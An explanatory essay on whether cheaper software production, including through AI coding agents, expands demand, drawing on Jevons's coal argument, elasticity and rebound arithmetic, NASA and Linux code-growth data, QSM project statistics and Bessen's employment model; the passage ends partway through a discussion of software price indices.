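# Demand expansion when software becomes cheaper to write

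## What does it mean for demand to grow when software gets cheaper?

Demand expansion means that people take on more software projects, or larger ones, because each unit of software has become cheaper to produce. Programming has repeatedly become easier, through higher-level languages, reusable libraries and, most recently, coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human guidance. Each improvement reduces the effort a project takes. A firm can then finish the same projects sooner or with fewer people, or it can build more systems and make them larger and more ambitious. Machine learning researchers, who spend much of their time writing software, face the same choice.

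### Jevons on coal

The economics of this question go back to 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, a book about what would happen to British industry as its coal became harder to reach. In the preface to the second edition of 1866, he explained that the danger was coal becoming expensive as pits got deeper, not the mines running empty. Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently had made people burn so much of it. He rejected as "wholly a confusion of ideas" the view of many contemporaries that better engines and furnaces would make up for the scarcity by doing the same work with less fuel.

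Jevons argued that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average tonnage burned in each. If ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal, each furnace burns less, and profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former level while total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

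Jevons found a starker case in the early steam engine. Thomas Savery's design wasted so much heat that it never came into practical use, so it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a century, engineers increased the work an engine did per bushel of coal ten- or fifteenfold, and steam power spread to draining mines, pumping town water and driving machinery.

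Jevons excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument because a family that burned less would mostly leave the coal for later generations. He also allowed that a single trade might not grow enough to offset the coal it saved, and in that case he relied on its progress stimulating other trades that burned coal. He applied the same reasoning to labour, which is the version relevant to programmers. New machinery puts people out of work for a time, he wrote, but demand for the cheaper product eventually increases employment. His example was seamstresses, who earned more after the sewing machine arrived.

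The Scottish figures show that coal use rose after the saving, but not that the saving caused the whole rise. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) points out that energy demand grows for many reasons, including economic growth. Only the growth caused by the efficiency gain belongs in the argument.

### Elasticity and rebound

Whether cheaper use raises or lowers total use depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which OpenStax's textbook chapter *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* defines as the percentage change in the quantity demanded divided by the percentage change in price. The result is negative because price and quantity move in opposite directions. With the minus sign dropped for convenience, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a one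 per cent price cut raises the quantity demanded by half a per cent. Demand is elastic above 1 and inelastic below it.

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that extra demand uses up. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of replacing an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year with a more efficient model that should save 10. If people respond to the lower running cost by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, rebound is 10 per cent. At 100 per cent, extra demand cancels the whole saving. Above 100 per cent, total use of the input rises. This is the Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call "backfire".

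In energy, measured rebound mostly falls well short of that. CCCEP (2015), a British research centre for climate economics, reproduced estimates that Steve Sorrell compiled in 2007. His best guess was 10 to 30 per cent for both car travel and home heating, although individual results for cars ran from 3 to 87 per cent. These figures cover only direct rebound, the extra driving or heating itself. UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, adds indirect effects, such as the energy used to produce other goods, to reach an economy-wide figure, which is much harder to measure. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in the research overall. Household driving and heating are close to the uses that Jevons set aside, so the low figures do not refute his claim about industry, but they are a reason not to treat his paradox as a law.

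### The arithmetic for a firm

Suppose a firm has ten programmers and a backlog of possible projects, each of which takes one programmer a year and costs £200,000. Each year, ten projects are worth more than that, and the firm does those ten. A new tool then lets a programmer finish the same project in three months, for £50,000, so every project worth more than £50,000 becomes worth doing.

How much work that creates depends on how many projects in the backlog fall between £50,000 and £200,000. If the firm finds ten such projects a year, it will do twenty in all and need five programmers. If it finds thirty, it will do forty and need all ten programmers. If it finds seventy, it will do eighty and have to hire ten more people. The economist DeLong (2026) makes the general point in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* that elasticity depends on the shape of the set of potential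 uses that are currently unprofitable.

More generally, suppose the labour per unit of software falls by a factor of k, which is 4 for this firm, and the price falls by the same factor. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the quantity demanded is proportional to the price raised to the power −e, so dividing the price by k multiplies output by k^e. Each unit needs 1/k of the labour it used to, so total labour is multiplied by k^e ÷ k, or k^(e−1).

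Rebound follows from the same quantities. If nobody wanted any more software, the firm would save a share (k−1)/k of its original labour. The additional output takes back (k^e−1)/k. Dividing what demand takes back by the expected saving gives a rebound of (k^e−1)/(k−1). For k = 4, the three backlogs correspond to three elasticities:

| Elasticity e | Output | Total labour | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
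| 0.5 | doubles | halves | 33% |
| 1 | quadruples | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | rises eightfold | doubles | 233% |

Energy economists often treat the elasticity as the rebound, so that 0.5 means extra use takes back 50 per cent of a saving. This works for small improvements, where k is barely above 1. For a fourfold improvement, the same elasticity gives a rebound of only 33 per cent, because output grows as the square root of k. It therefore doubles, but it would have to quadruple to use up the whole saving.

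The k in the formula must apply to finished software, and it is usually smaller than the speedup in writing code. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's labour and becomes four times faster while nothing else changes, the project still needs 70 per cent of the old labour, so k is about 1.4. With an elasticity of 1.5, output would then rise by about 70 per cent, whereas a k of 4 would increase it eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI mainly compresses the executing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that gains in coding productivity did not fully pass through to software output; with coding agents, code review became the bottleneck. The same problem arises in energy research. Dimitropoulos and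 Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, show that rebound shrinks when the efficient device costs more to buy or takes more of its owner's time, and that studies that consider only fuel prices tend to overstate it.

Assuming a constant elasticity is also a simplification. The economist James Bessen found that demand for textiles, steel and cars was highly elastic at first and later became inelastic, so an estimate from one period may not hold in the next.

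### Three claims that people run together

People discussing cheaper software often mix up three claims: that more software gets made, that more programming labour gets used, and that a given project finishes no sooner.

For more software to get made, the elasticity e only has to be above zero, and a firm with a single extra project worth doing meets that condition. The claim that software output grows more than in proportion to the fall in cost is much stronger, and requires e to be above 1. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, the software engineering researcher Schieferdecker (2026) applies the Jevons paradox to software only as a heuristic, and treats whether such growth happens as an empirical question that can't be settled from productivity gains alone.

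More programming labour also requires an elasticity above 1. The programmer Kent Beck describes economics as giving two contradictory answers here, substitution of machines for people and the Jevons effect. The formula includes both: substitution divides labour by k, the demand response multiplies it by k^e, and e determines which effect is larger. But the formula does not distinguish between professional developers' labour and other people's. Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, raised the possibility that cheap code would increase demand for custom software enough to increase demand for professional engineers too. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, agrees that there will be more software but not that there will be more developers, partly because he expects restaurant owners, coaches and teachers to build their own tools with AI. If he is right about who will build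 the software, total labour on it could rise while the profession shrinks. DeLong takes up the journalist Annie Lowrey's comparison with the steam engine, which enriched coal owners and impoverished horse breeders, and it is not obvious which group programmers resemble.

Whether a given project finishes sooner depends on its scope, meaning the features, size and quality it sets out to deliver, so elasticity alone does not determine it. The firm with an elasticity of 1, whose ten programmers now produce four times as much, could do forty projects of the old size in a year, with one programmer on each. A payroll system that used to take a year would then take three months. The firm could instead keep to ten projects and make each four times as large, in which case the payroll system would still take a year. Output and labour are the same either way. Computer scientists measure the first kind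 of gain as a fixed-size speedup, which is how much sooner the same job finishes, and the second as a fixed-time speedup, which is how much larger a job fits in the same time. Scheduling also matters, since a programmer who juggles four small projects all year may finish none of them early.

Travel offers a close parallel. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, drawing on earlier work by Binswanger, describe a rebound in time as well as energy. When transport gets faster, people travel further, which uses up some or all of the time saved, so the total time they spend travelling may hardly fall.

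### The forms expansion can take

Jevons calculated total coal use by multiplying the number of works by the coal burned in each. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell split the growth of energy use more finely, into the number of devices, their size and how much people use them. Cheaper driving may lead to more cars, heavier cars or longer drives, and a study that measures only the distance driven will miss the increase in weight. A count of new applications likewise misses the growth of existing ones.

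The simplest form of growth is that people build more systems, some of them small and short-lived. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake (writing as davidsj) describes a script that an agent writes in seven minutes and that runs once, replacing two hours of manual work. He also mentions departmental tools that would never have been approved at a prioritisation meeting. Demand also grows when systems get larger, as when a payroll program takes on holidays, expenses and tax filings.

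The extra effort can also go into quality, such as more testing, faster responses or a better interface. The blog post *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026) argues that the websites of dentists, schools and government departments are bad because their owners cannot afford better ones at current prices. It also assumes that demand for software has no practical upper limit over the next ten years, which Seldo admits is speculative. Finally, cheap software reaches users who could not afford any before, or who made do with a standard product. Schmidt, for example, built a newsletter tool and a system for managing his coaching clients, both only for his own use.

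All this growth comes from projects further down the firm's backlog. The original projects were worth more than £200,000 each and the new ones are worth less, so the number of projects rises faster than their total value.

### The same question in machine learning research

In machine learning, programmers write code that adjusts a model, essentially a very large set of numbers, until it performs well on example data. This adjustment is called training, and testing the result is called evaluation. An experiment is one or more training or evaluation runs made to answer a question, such as whether removing duplicate documents from the data improves a model's answers. The pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares the data, trains the model and evaluates it. Experiments run on compute, which is processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips.

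Coding tools reduce the labour of building pipelines and setting up experiments, but they do not by themselves add chips. The value of k for a whole experiment therefore depends on how its cost is split between researchers' time and compute.

Suppose a team wants a model that reaches a certain score on a test. With faster tools, it could run the experiments it had planned and reach that score earlier. It could instead run more experiments, or bigger ones with more complex pipelines, and reach the score no earlier than before. As with software, the number of experiments, the labour and compute they use, and the date the team reaches its goal can change independently.

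Two papers apply similar reasoning to related activities. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes a Jevons hypothesis for evaluation by machines. Organisations will use more of it in total when its cost and delay fall far enough, provided that they have substantial unmet demand and that other costs, such as integration and review, do not dominate. The paper warns against treating the analogy as a law. For compute, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the familiar result that when the price of using AI models falls, total spending on compute rises only if the elasticity is above 1. It divides the response into a scale effect and an effect of more complex AI agents, much as Jevons separated the number of furnaces from the coal used in each.

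Making the payroll system four times larger changes what the firm has to deliver, but a research team can run four times as many experiments without changing its goal. The extra experiments may bring the team closer to that goal by supplying an answer it was missing, or they may only fill the time that the tools freed.

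## As programming got easier, did systems grow or did projects get shorter?

Engineers who measured long-lived systems, such as spacecraft software and the Linux operating system, mostly found that these systems kept growing as programming got easier. But a consultancy that collects data on finished business projects found that its average project delivered a third as much new code in the 2010s as in the 1980s, and took less than half as long.

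The two findings measure different things, systems and projects. A project ends when its code goes into use, but a system can grow for decades and may pass through dozens of projects. Systems could therefore have grown while projects got shorter, although this explanation fits the timing of the changes better in some decades than in others.

### Systems that kept growing

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra (1972) recalled that early programmers struggled to fit their programs into slow machines with little memory, and that many expected the difficulty to disappear once machines improved. Machines then became more than a thousand times more powerful, but society's ambition to apply them "grew in proportion". Programmers now had to build things they had not dared to dream of a few years earlier, which led to what people in the field called the software crisis.

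Dijkstra also predicted that before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the systems that then strained their abilities with a few per cent of the labour and almost no bugs. He thought so partly because software cost about as much as the hardware it ran on, and manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold, so customers would not accept software that stayed as expensive as before. He still expected programming to stay hard, because better tools would free programmers to attempt problems that were then far beyond them. The lecture contains no measurements. In it, Dijkstra mostly attributes the growth in ambition to more powerful machines, and only his warning about better tools concerns the effect of easier programming.

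Some of the longest records of software size come from spaceflight. After software problems on several missions, NASA counted the code on its spacecraft for its *Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009). The Mariner 6 probe of 1969 had 30 lines, the Viking mission to Mars of 1975 about 5,000, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter of 2005 about 545,000. NASA fitted a trend of roughly tenfold growth every ten years, but the rate depends a good deal on the starting point, and from Viking to the 2005 orbiter it was a little under fivefold per decade.

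NASA's main explanation was that missions had become more ambitious. A lander descending to Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a probe that is out of contact for days has to deal with its own faults. Some instruments also produce more data than the radio link can carry, so onboard software has to select and compress it. Engineers put these functions into software because processors had become so powerful, light and cheap that software was the most cost-effective way to provide them.

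Software did not grow in some parts of NASA. Missions from its Goddard Space Flight Center between 1997 and 2009 had between 28,400 and 149,500 lines of code, with no upward trend. The Applied Physics Laboratory and Marshall Space Flight Center showed no upward trend either, although Marshall's figures were for engine controllers and other subsystems. Goddard's staff weren't surprised, because many of their science missions resemble one another. They did expect much more code for LISA, a planned mission of three spacecraft flying in formation, with twice as many control modes and sensors. All these centres presumably had access to better tools and processors, so the difference in growth seems to come from what the missions had to do.

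A popular comparison is between the software of the Apollo spacecraft and that of Orion, the crew capsule NASA was designing in the 2000s. Steve Jolly, in *Is Software Broken?*, an article for NASA's *ASK Magazine*, wrote that Apollo's 36,000 words of assembly language had grown to one million lines of high-level code on Orion. The apparent ratio of 28 understates the growth, because a line of high-level code usually stands for several of the machine instructions that assembly language spells out individually. NASA's study put Apollo at 8,500 lines and Orion at more than 100 times that. But 36,000 words was also about the most that Apollo's computer could store, so the comparison reflects memory as much as programming.

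Counts of code vary even for one spacecraft. Jolly reports 250,000 lines for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, less than half NASA's figure, presumably because he used a different counting rule. NASA also warned that lines of code are a poor measure of what software does. Jolly's comparison of two spacecraft is more consistent. The Mars Global Surveyor of the mid-1990s had 113,000 lines, and the 2005 orbiter had more than twice as many, although their functions were similar.

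Meir Lehman, who began formulating his laws of software evolution in the 1970s, held that people must keep adding functions to a program throughout its life to keep its users satisfied. Developers disagree about how this affects their speed. According to *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?* (2023), some expect work to slow as the code and the team grow, while others expect it to speed up as engineers get to know the code and their tools improve.

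Researchers have favoured Linux for testing Lehman's law because its whole history is public. In *The Linux kernel as a case study in software evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson (2010) examined 810 versions of the kernel, the core of the operating system, released over 14 years. They pointed out that its growth can be measured in functions, by counting system calls (the requests that other programs can make to it), as well as in lines of code. The kernel grew from 2 million lines in 2001 to more than 9 million in 2011, according to *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014).

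Much of the new code consisted of device drivers, according to *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024). Any one computer needs only a few of these, so a kernel four times larger does not give each user four times as much functionality. The growth in drivers also has a cause separate from easier programming, since manufacturers keep releasing new hardware that Linux has to support.

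*The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten, 2016) analysed 404 million lines of code, most of it from open-source projects. The median project grew by 21 per cent a year, which doubles its size about every 42 months, and the middle half of projects grew by 8 to 47 per cent a year. The study kept only projects whose size generally increased, so its figures show the growth rate of systems that were growing, but not how common growth is.

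Deshpande and Riehle, researchers at the software company SAP, studied more than 5,000 active open-source projects and found that both the total code and the number of projects were growing exponentially. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) found that the exponential growth in code lasted only until 2009. The amount of code that developers added peaked in April 2013 and had fallen back to its 2005 level by 2020. Programming hardly became harder in those years, so making it easier does not guarantee faster growth.

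The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), regarded much of the growth as waste. Around 1970, he wrote, a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed 100 times as much, although they still inserted, deleted and moved text. He repeated two half-joking laws. He credited Parkinson with the first, that software expands to fill the available memory. He credited Reiser with the second, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster, but programmers now usually call it Wirth's law.

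Wirth thought that better hardware made bulky software tolerable, and that vendors made things worse by adopting almost any feature users wanted. But he suspected time pressure most of all, because engineers in a hurry add more code, while a simpler design takes several rounds of revision. If he was right, some systems grew because their makers were trying to finish sooner, so a large system and a short schedule are not really alternatives.

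Wirth's counterexample was Oberon, an operating system with its own compiler, editors and networking, which he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote within three years. The core took up less than 200 kilobytes. Wirth gave most of the credit for their speed to a strictly typed programming language, whose compiler catches many inconsistencies before the program runs. The two men used the better tool to keep the team small and the schedule short, which they could do because they left out everything they considered inessential, including pictures and icons in the basic system. A vendor competing on features would have found it harder to leave things out.

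### Projects that got shorter

The main evidence on project length comes from Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a firm that helps clients estimate how long software will take. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024) covers more than 10,000 business projects, such as payroll, billing and inventory systems, that finished after 1980. Project length runs from the start of requirements and design until the system goes into use. Effort includes analysis, coding, testing, documentation and management. Size includes only the code that a team wrote or changed for that release.

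| Decade | Length (months) | Effort (person-hours) | Team size | New or changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 16.5 | 17,328 | 5.5 | 71,500 |
| 1990s | 9.8 | 14,079 | 6.8 | 64,100 |
| 2000s | 7.5 | 8,454 | 6.3 | 33,900 |
| 2010s | 7.3 | 9,213 | 6.9 | 23,500 |

The 2019 edition, QSM's *Long Term Trends from 40 Years of Completed Software Project Data*, gives nearly the same schedules, 16.1 months in the 1980s and 7.3 months after 2010. It also repeats a finding from QSM's 2006 almanac that average size fell from about 85,000 lines in the early 1980s to 28,000 in the early 2000s. The size and schedule comparisons therefore cover different periods.

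The decade averages suggest that projects got shorter in two stages, for different reasons. From the 1980s to the 1990s, average project duration fell by 41 per cent, while the amount of code fell by only 10 per cent. COBOL was the main language in both decades, so the line counts are roughly comparable. This is close to a fixed-size speedup, in which developers finish the same job sooner.

Easier programming seems to explain little of why projects got shorter, however. Hours of work per line of code fell by about 9 per cent, while hours worked in each month of a project rose by 37 per cent, because teams got larger and started building before the design was complete. Firms mostly finished sooner by doing more of the work at once. QSM also suspects that the late 1990s look better than they were, because so many projects prepared old systems for the year 2000, which required little original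 design.

The average project of the 2010s had 63 per cent less new code than the average project of the 1990s but took only 26 per cent less time. Work per line rose by almost 80 per cent. QSM suggests reasons including more complicated architecture, since a business system now has to exchange data with many others, and larger teams than the work required. Some of the extra work may have gone into quality. In the 1980s, a new system in its first month of use typically ran for 3.5 days before a defect appeared, compared with 5.4 days by the 2010s.

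Most of the fall in project size was a real reduction in what each project newly delivered. QSM measured size in lines of code and in function points, which are based on the functions and interfaces that a system offers its users. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, average function points per project fell by 59 per cent and lines of code by 67 per cent, so more expressive languages account for only a small part of the decline in lines.

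As a rough comparison, if an average project now delivers 41 per cent of the functions it did in the 1980s, it takes about 2.4 projects to match one from then. Carried out one after another at 7.3 months each, they would take almost 18 months, slightly longer than the original 16.5. This calculation understates how fast modern teams can work, because small projects can run side by side. QSM also finds that large projects get more done per hour, so a single big project today would probably finish sooner than a chain of small ones. Even so, the averages for the 2010s are no evidence that a fixed amount of new business software arrives sooner than it did in the 1980s, although users do get the first part of it much sooner.

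### Did a project become one release of a growing system?

Linux has combined short schedules with steady growth. *Perpetual Development* (Dror Feitelson, 2011) describes how Linux developers keep extending one body of code and release new versions along the way. At first they tied each major version to a large feature, which took around two years, and smaller features that were ready had to wait. Preparing, testing and then supporting the version 2.4 release took at least 20 months by itself.

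With version 2.6 the Linux developers switched to a timetable, and since 2004 they have released a new kernel every two or three months. A feature that misses one release can go into the next. A database like QSM's would have recorded a few two-year projects followed by dozens of ten-week ones, even though the change did not require anyone to program faster. The kernel meanwhile grew more than fourfold in a decade.

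Business software projects may also have turned into releases of existing systems, and QSM's records allow a partial test. If they did, the share of new systems should have fallen as projects shrank. New systems, which QSM defines as those with 75 per cent new functions, made up 43 per cent of projects in the 1990s, 51 per cent in the 2000s and 31 per cent in the 2010s.

The timing doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that projects became smaller and shorter because more of them were enhancement or maintenance work. Average size almost halved between the 1990s and the 2000s, while the share of new systems was rising. The shift towards enhancement and maintenance came after 2010, when project length had nearly stopped changing. The 1980s projects aren't classified by type, so the data can't show whether a change in the type of work contributed to the large fall in length between the 1980s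 and the 1990s.

Firms may have started launching new systems in a small first version and extending them later, as Linux's developers did. The first version would still count as a new system. This fits the smaller projects of the 2000s, but confirming it would require following individual systems from one project to the next, and QSM's averages treat each project separately. Also, only about 58 per cent of projects reported a class.

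Another possible explanation is that teams use more libraries. A team that assembles a system from existing code can deliver as much as before while writing less, and QSM's figures for lines and function points both exclude the existing part. Large-scale reuse certainly happens. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), a blog post in memory of Wirth, complains about simple products that import 1,600 packages written by other people.

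QSM's evidence on reuse is contradictory, though. Its 2014 study reported that the reused share of code fell from about 50 per cent in the 1980s to 35 per cent in the 2000s. The 2019 edition reported a rise over the same decades, from about 40 per cent to 50 per cent. Between the two editions, QSM had received more data, some of it on old projects. By 2024 fewer clients were reporting their reused code, and QSM said comparisons over time had become harder.

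The trend reverses when older projects are added, which is a reminder that the sample is not random. The data come from QSM's clients, and QSM accepts about 40 per cent of the projects it receives in each update. The leading industry also changed, from finance in the 1980s to telecommunications and other utilities in the 1990s, manufacturing in the 2000s and finance again in the 2010s. Few firms collected such measurements in the early 1980s, and those that did may have run unusually large projects. Between the 2019 and 2024 editions, the average size for the most recent decade dropped from 29,600 lines to 23,500. The schedule figures are more trustworthy, since they barely changed between editions and the medians fell along with the averages.

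QSM also gives some of the credit to agile development, in which teams work in short cycles of fixed length and fit the features to the time. Faster programming changes how much such a team delivers in a cycle but not when the cycle ends. Agile development can't account for the steepest fall in project length, which came before the Agile Manifesto of 2001 gave the movement its name, although earlier incremental methods may have contributed. It better explains why the average has stayed near seven months ever since.

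### Systems that can't arrive in pieces

Some software has to be nearly complete before it is useful. Feitelson's example is the control software of a new fighter plane, which couldn't fly with a small first version. When developers make such a system more ambitious, they can't leave the extra work for later releases. The project takes longer unless their tools save enough time to offset that work.

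In the United States, better tools seem to have saved about enough time to offset the growing complexity of weapons. In *Software Development May Drive Future Acquisition Cycle Times* (2016), David Tate looked at 30 years of weapons programmes for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Weapons generally weren't taking longer to develop and field, although the most advanced systems had become enormously more complex. Tate credits the much better tools that hardware engineers had acquired, including computer-aided design and manufacturing and physics-based simulation. The military got more elaborate weapons on about the same schedule, which is a fixed-time speedup.

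The exceptions were the most expensive, complex and visible programmes. Tate's summary charts cycle times but does not measure complexity, so the offset is his interpretation of why schedules stayed level. Budget cycles or fixed testing procedures could also have kept them from getting shorter. Still, the average weapon did not arrive much sooner, even though engineers had tools that would have produced the older designs faster.

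Tate thought that software would upset this balance. Programmers' hourly productivity had improved far less than hardware designers', while cheap computing had encouraged engineers to move more and more functions into software. At first this worked very well, making weapons more flexible and quicker to develop. But once software dominates a system, it determines how long development takes, as it already did for space probes by the mid-2000s. His models implied that a weapon with more than a few million lines of code could need a decade for the software alone. He proposed either asking for less or finding a breakthrough in how people write software.

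The launch window for a mission to another planet fixes the date, so the engineers have to adjust everything else. Jolly describes a fault that his colleagues discovered while testing the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. A chip could go on supplying old readings from the sun sensor, which might have left the spacecraft without power. They had no time to change the electronics before launch, so they wrote additional software to detect the fault and reset the equipment or switch to a backup. The orbiter ended up with more code because code was the only thing they could still change in time. Its line count alone would show that the software grew, but not that the extra code kept the project on schedule.

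### Cheaper programming or cheaper computers?

While programming was getting easier, memory and processors were rapidly getting cheaper, and most accounts attribute some of software's growth to the hardware. Dijkstra treated it as the main cause. NASA put ambitious missions first among the causes, and said engineers met those ambitions in software because processors were cheap. Hatton and colleagues attribute the growth to users who always want more and hardware that can accommodate it. If cheap computers were the whole explanation, this history would be weak evidence of what happens when only programming becomes cheaper.

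The weapons Tate describes are the strongest evidence that systems grew because hardware improved. Programmers' productivity rose slowly, yet engineers kept moving functions into software because the computing power was available. Apollo shows that hardware could also limit growth, since its computer could not have held a much larger program, however easy that program was to write.

Cheap hardware can't be the whole explanation, however, because code grew much more slowly than hardware capacity. Hatton and colleagues compare their 42-month doubling time for code with the 24 months of Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of components on a chip. Over the 30 years from Viking to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, doubling every 24 months would multiply the components on a chip by about 33,000, whereas the code grew about 109-fold. NASA expected Orion to have over 100 times Apollo's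 code but thousands of times its memory and processing power. After Apollo, something other than hardware was limiting the size of programs. The labour of writing and testing them is the obvious candidate, although limited demand would have the same effect.

Cheaper programming must also help explain how the growth was affordable. According to NASA's study, software systems had become a thousand times larger since 1968, while their cost remained a small fraction of the total budget. Unless budgets rose about as fast as the code, each line must have become far cheaper to provide. Part of the saving came from better languages and tools, and part came from reusing software that had already flown, which NASA's managers were under strong pressure to do.

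A system can also grow without either kind of saving. If programmers write the same amount every year and delete less than they add, the code gets steadily longer. This would produce the roughly straight-line growth that *Faults in Linux 2.6* reports for most parts of the kernel. Growth at a constant percentage, as Hatton and colleagues point out, requires an exponentially increasing supply of programming effort, which means more programmers, more productive ones or both. A long upward curve is therefore weak evidence of demand expansion unless someone has also counted the people working on the system.

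Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall in the cost of programming, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. High-level languages and large libraries save programmers' time partly by using more memory and processing power. The program that imports 1,600 packages is bulky, as Wirth would have complained, but its author did not have to write them. Apollo's computer had too little memory and processing power for its programmers to make that trade.

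Separating the effects of cheaper programming from those of cheaper computers requires a period in which programming became much cheaper but ordinary computers did not. QSM's data on business projects don't include one, because work per line of code fell only slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s and then rose. The spread of AI coding tools comes closer, because they cut the labour of writing code within a few years, much too quickly for cheaper memory and processors to explain what followed.

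## Does cheaper software mean more or less work for programmers?

Cheaper software creates more work for programmers when it opens up many uses that people could not afford before, and less when people already have most of the software they want. The number of programmers grew for decades while programming got easier, which suggests that cheaper software has been opening up many new uses. That growth has slowed in the United States since late 2022, and people who study or manage programmers disagree about what comes next.

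### How an industry's demand runs out

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, tried to explain why employment in an industry can rise for decades as machines take over more of the work, then fall as that automation continues. He started from Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that buyers value the same good differently for different uses. If stone gets cheaper, existing users save money, and other people start using it instead of brick or to pave roads.

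Bessen applied this to cloth. People value a first set of clothes much more than curtains. Suppose they buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Each time the price falls below the value of another use, sales grow by the amount of cloth that use needs.

Technology lowers the price. If each worker makes A units and earns a wage w, competition pushes the price down to w/A. Employment is the quantity people buy at that price divided by A, so doubling A creates jobs only if people buy more than twice as much. This again requires an elasticity above 1.

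In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand changes as the price falls. When the price is high, people buy very little, so a few new uses increase demand by a large percentage. When the price is low, they already buy nearly all they could want, so the remaining uses add little. The elasticity at price p is p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p)), where f(p) is the density of uses worth about p and 1 − F(p) is the share worth more than p. Bessen proved that for several common distributions of value, including the normal and the lognormal, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

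A made-up example shows the effect on jobs. In it, there are 100 possible programs of equal size, with values spread evenly from zero to the cost of 100 hours of programming.

| Hours to write one program | Programs worth writing | Total hours of work | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.1 |

People write more programs at every step, but the work peaks halfway and then returns to where it started.

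Bessen estimated elasticities near the beginning and end of three industries' growth in the United States:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, cotton workers' productivity rose almost thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Employment fell later, from over 300,000 production workers in broadwoven textiles in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000, although imports caused some of the losses in both industries.

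Bessen called these elasticities very rough. He assumed that the values of uses followed a lognormal distribution. That assumption guarantees that elasticity declines as the price falls, so the decline is not an independent finding. The better evidence is that employment calculated from his demand curves closely followed actual employment over long periods, apart from interruptions such as the Depression and the growth of imports.

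Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal for software. The first is that the list of uses is fixed, although Bessen acknowledged that new technology can add to it. A list of possible programs made in 1980 would not have included phone apps, and additions like that can keep demand elastic for longer than the model implies. The second is that machines help workers without replacing them entirely. If AI did the whole job, even very elastic demand for software would create no work for programmers. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation, but he limited his forecast for AI to the next ten or twenty years.

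### Where is software on the curve?

The number of US programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists about 1.9 million jobs in those occupations in 2024. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, and the economy grew, so employment would probably have risen even if programming had stayed as hard as it was. The growth therefore does not prove the simplest reading, which is that demand was elastic throughout and software is still on the rising part of Bessen's curve.

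The trend also depends on which jobs count as programming. The US government separates software developers, who also design systems, from computer programmers, who mostly write code based on other people's designs. In its projections for 2023 to 2033, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected jobs for developers to grow by 17.9 per cent and jobs for programmers to shrink by 9.6 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the number of programmer jobs was already shrinking before AI coding tools arrived.

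Investment figures seem to be more direct evidence. Fleming (2023), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, reports that software rose from 8.5 per cent of real US business investment in 2002 to 21.9 per cent in 2022. Real spending on software grew by 10.5 per cent a year, while the official price index for software fell by 1.6 per cent a year. Dividing the growth in spending by the fall in price gives an apparent price elasticity of demand of more than 6.

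That calculation isn't reliable, because firms write much of this software for their own use or commission it for a single purpose, so nobody observes a market price for it. According to Fleming, government statisticians rely largely on the prices of packaged software and the wages of programmers and systems analysts, then adjust for changes in productivity. Suppose wages rise by 3 per cent and the statisticians allow for a 2 per cent gain in productivity. A wage-based index then rises by about 1 per cent, even if programmers have actually become 20 per cent more productive.

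Other economists have found much faster price falls. Fleming cites estimates by Byrne and Corrado of 3.5 to 5.5 per cent a year for different periods between 1994 and 2014, and his own estimate for 2015 to 2020 is 7.6 per cent. His figure also rests on the assumption that productivity at software companies is a good guide to the productivity of programmers in other businesses.

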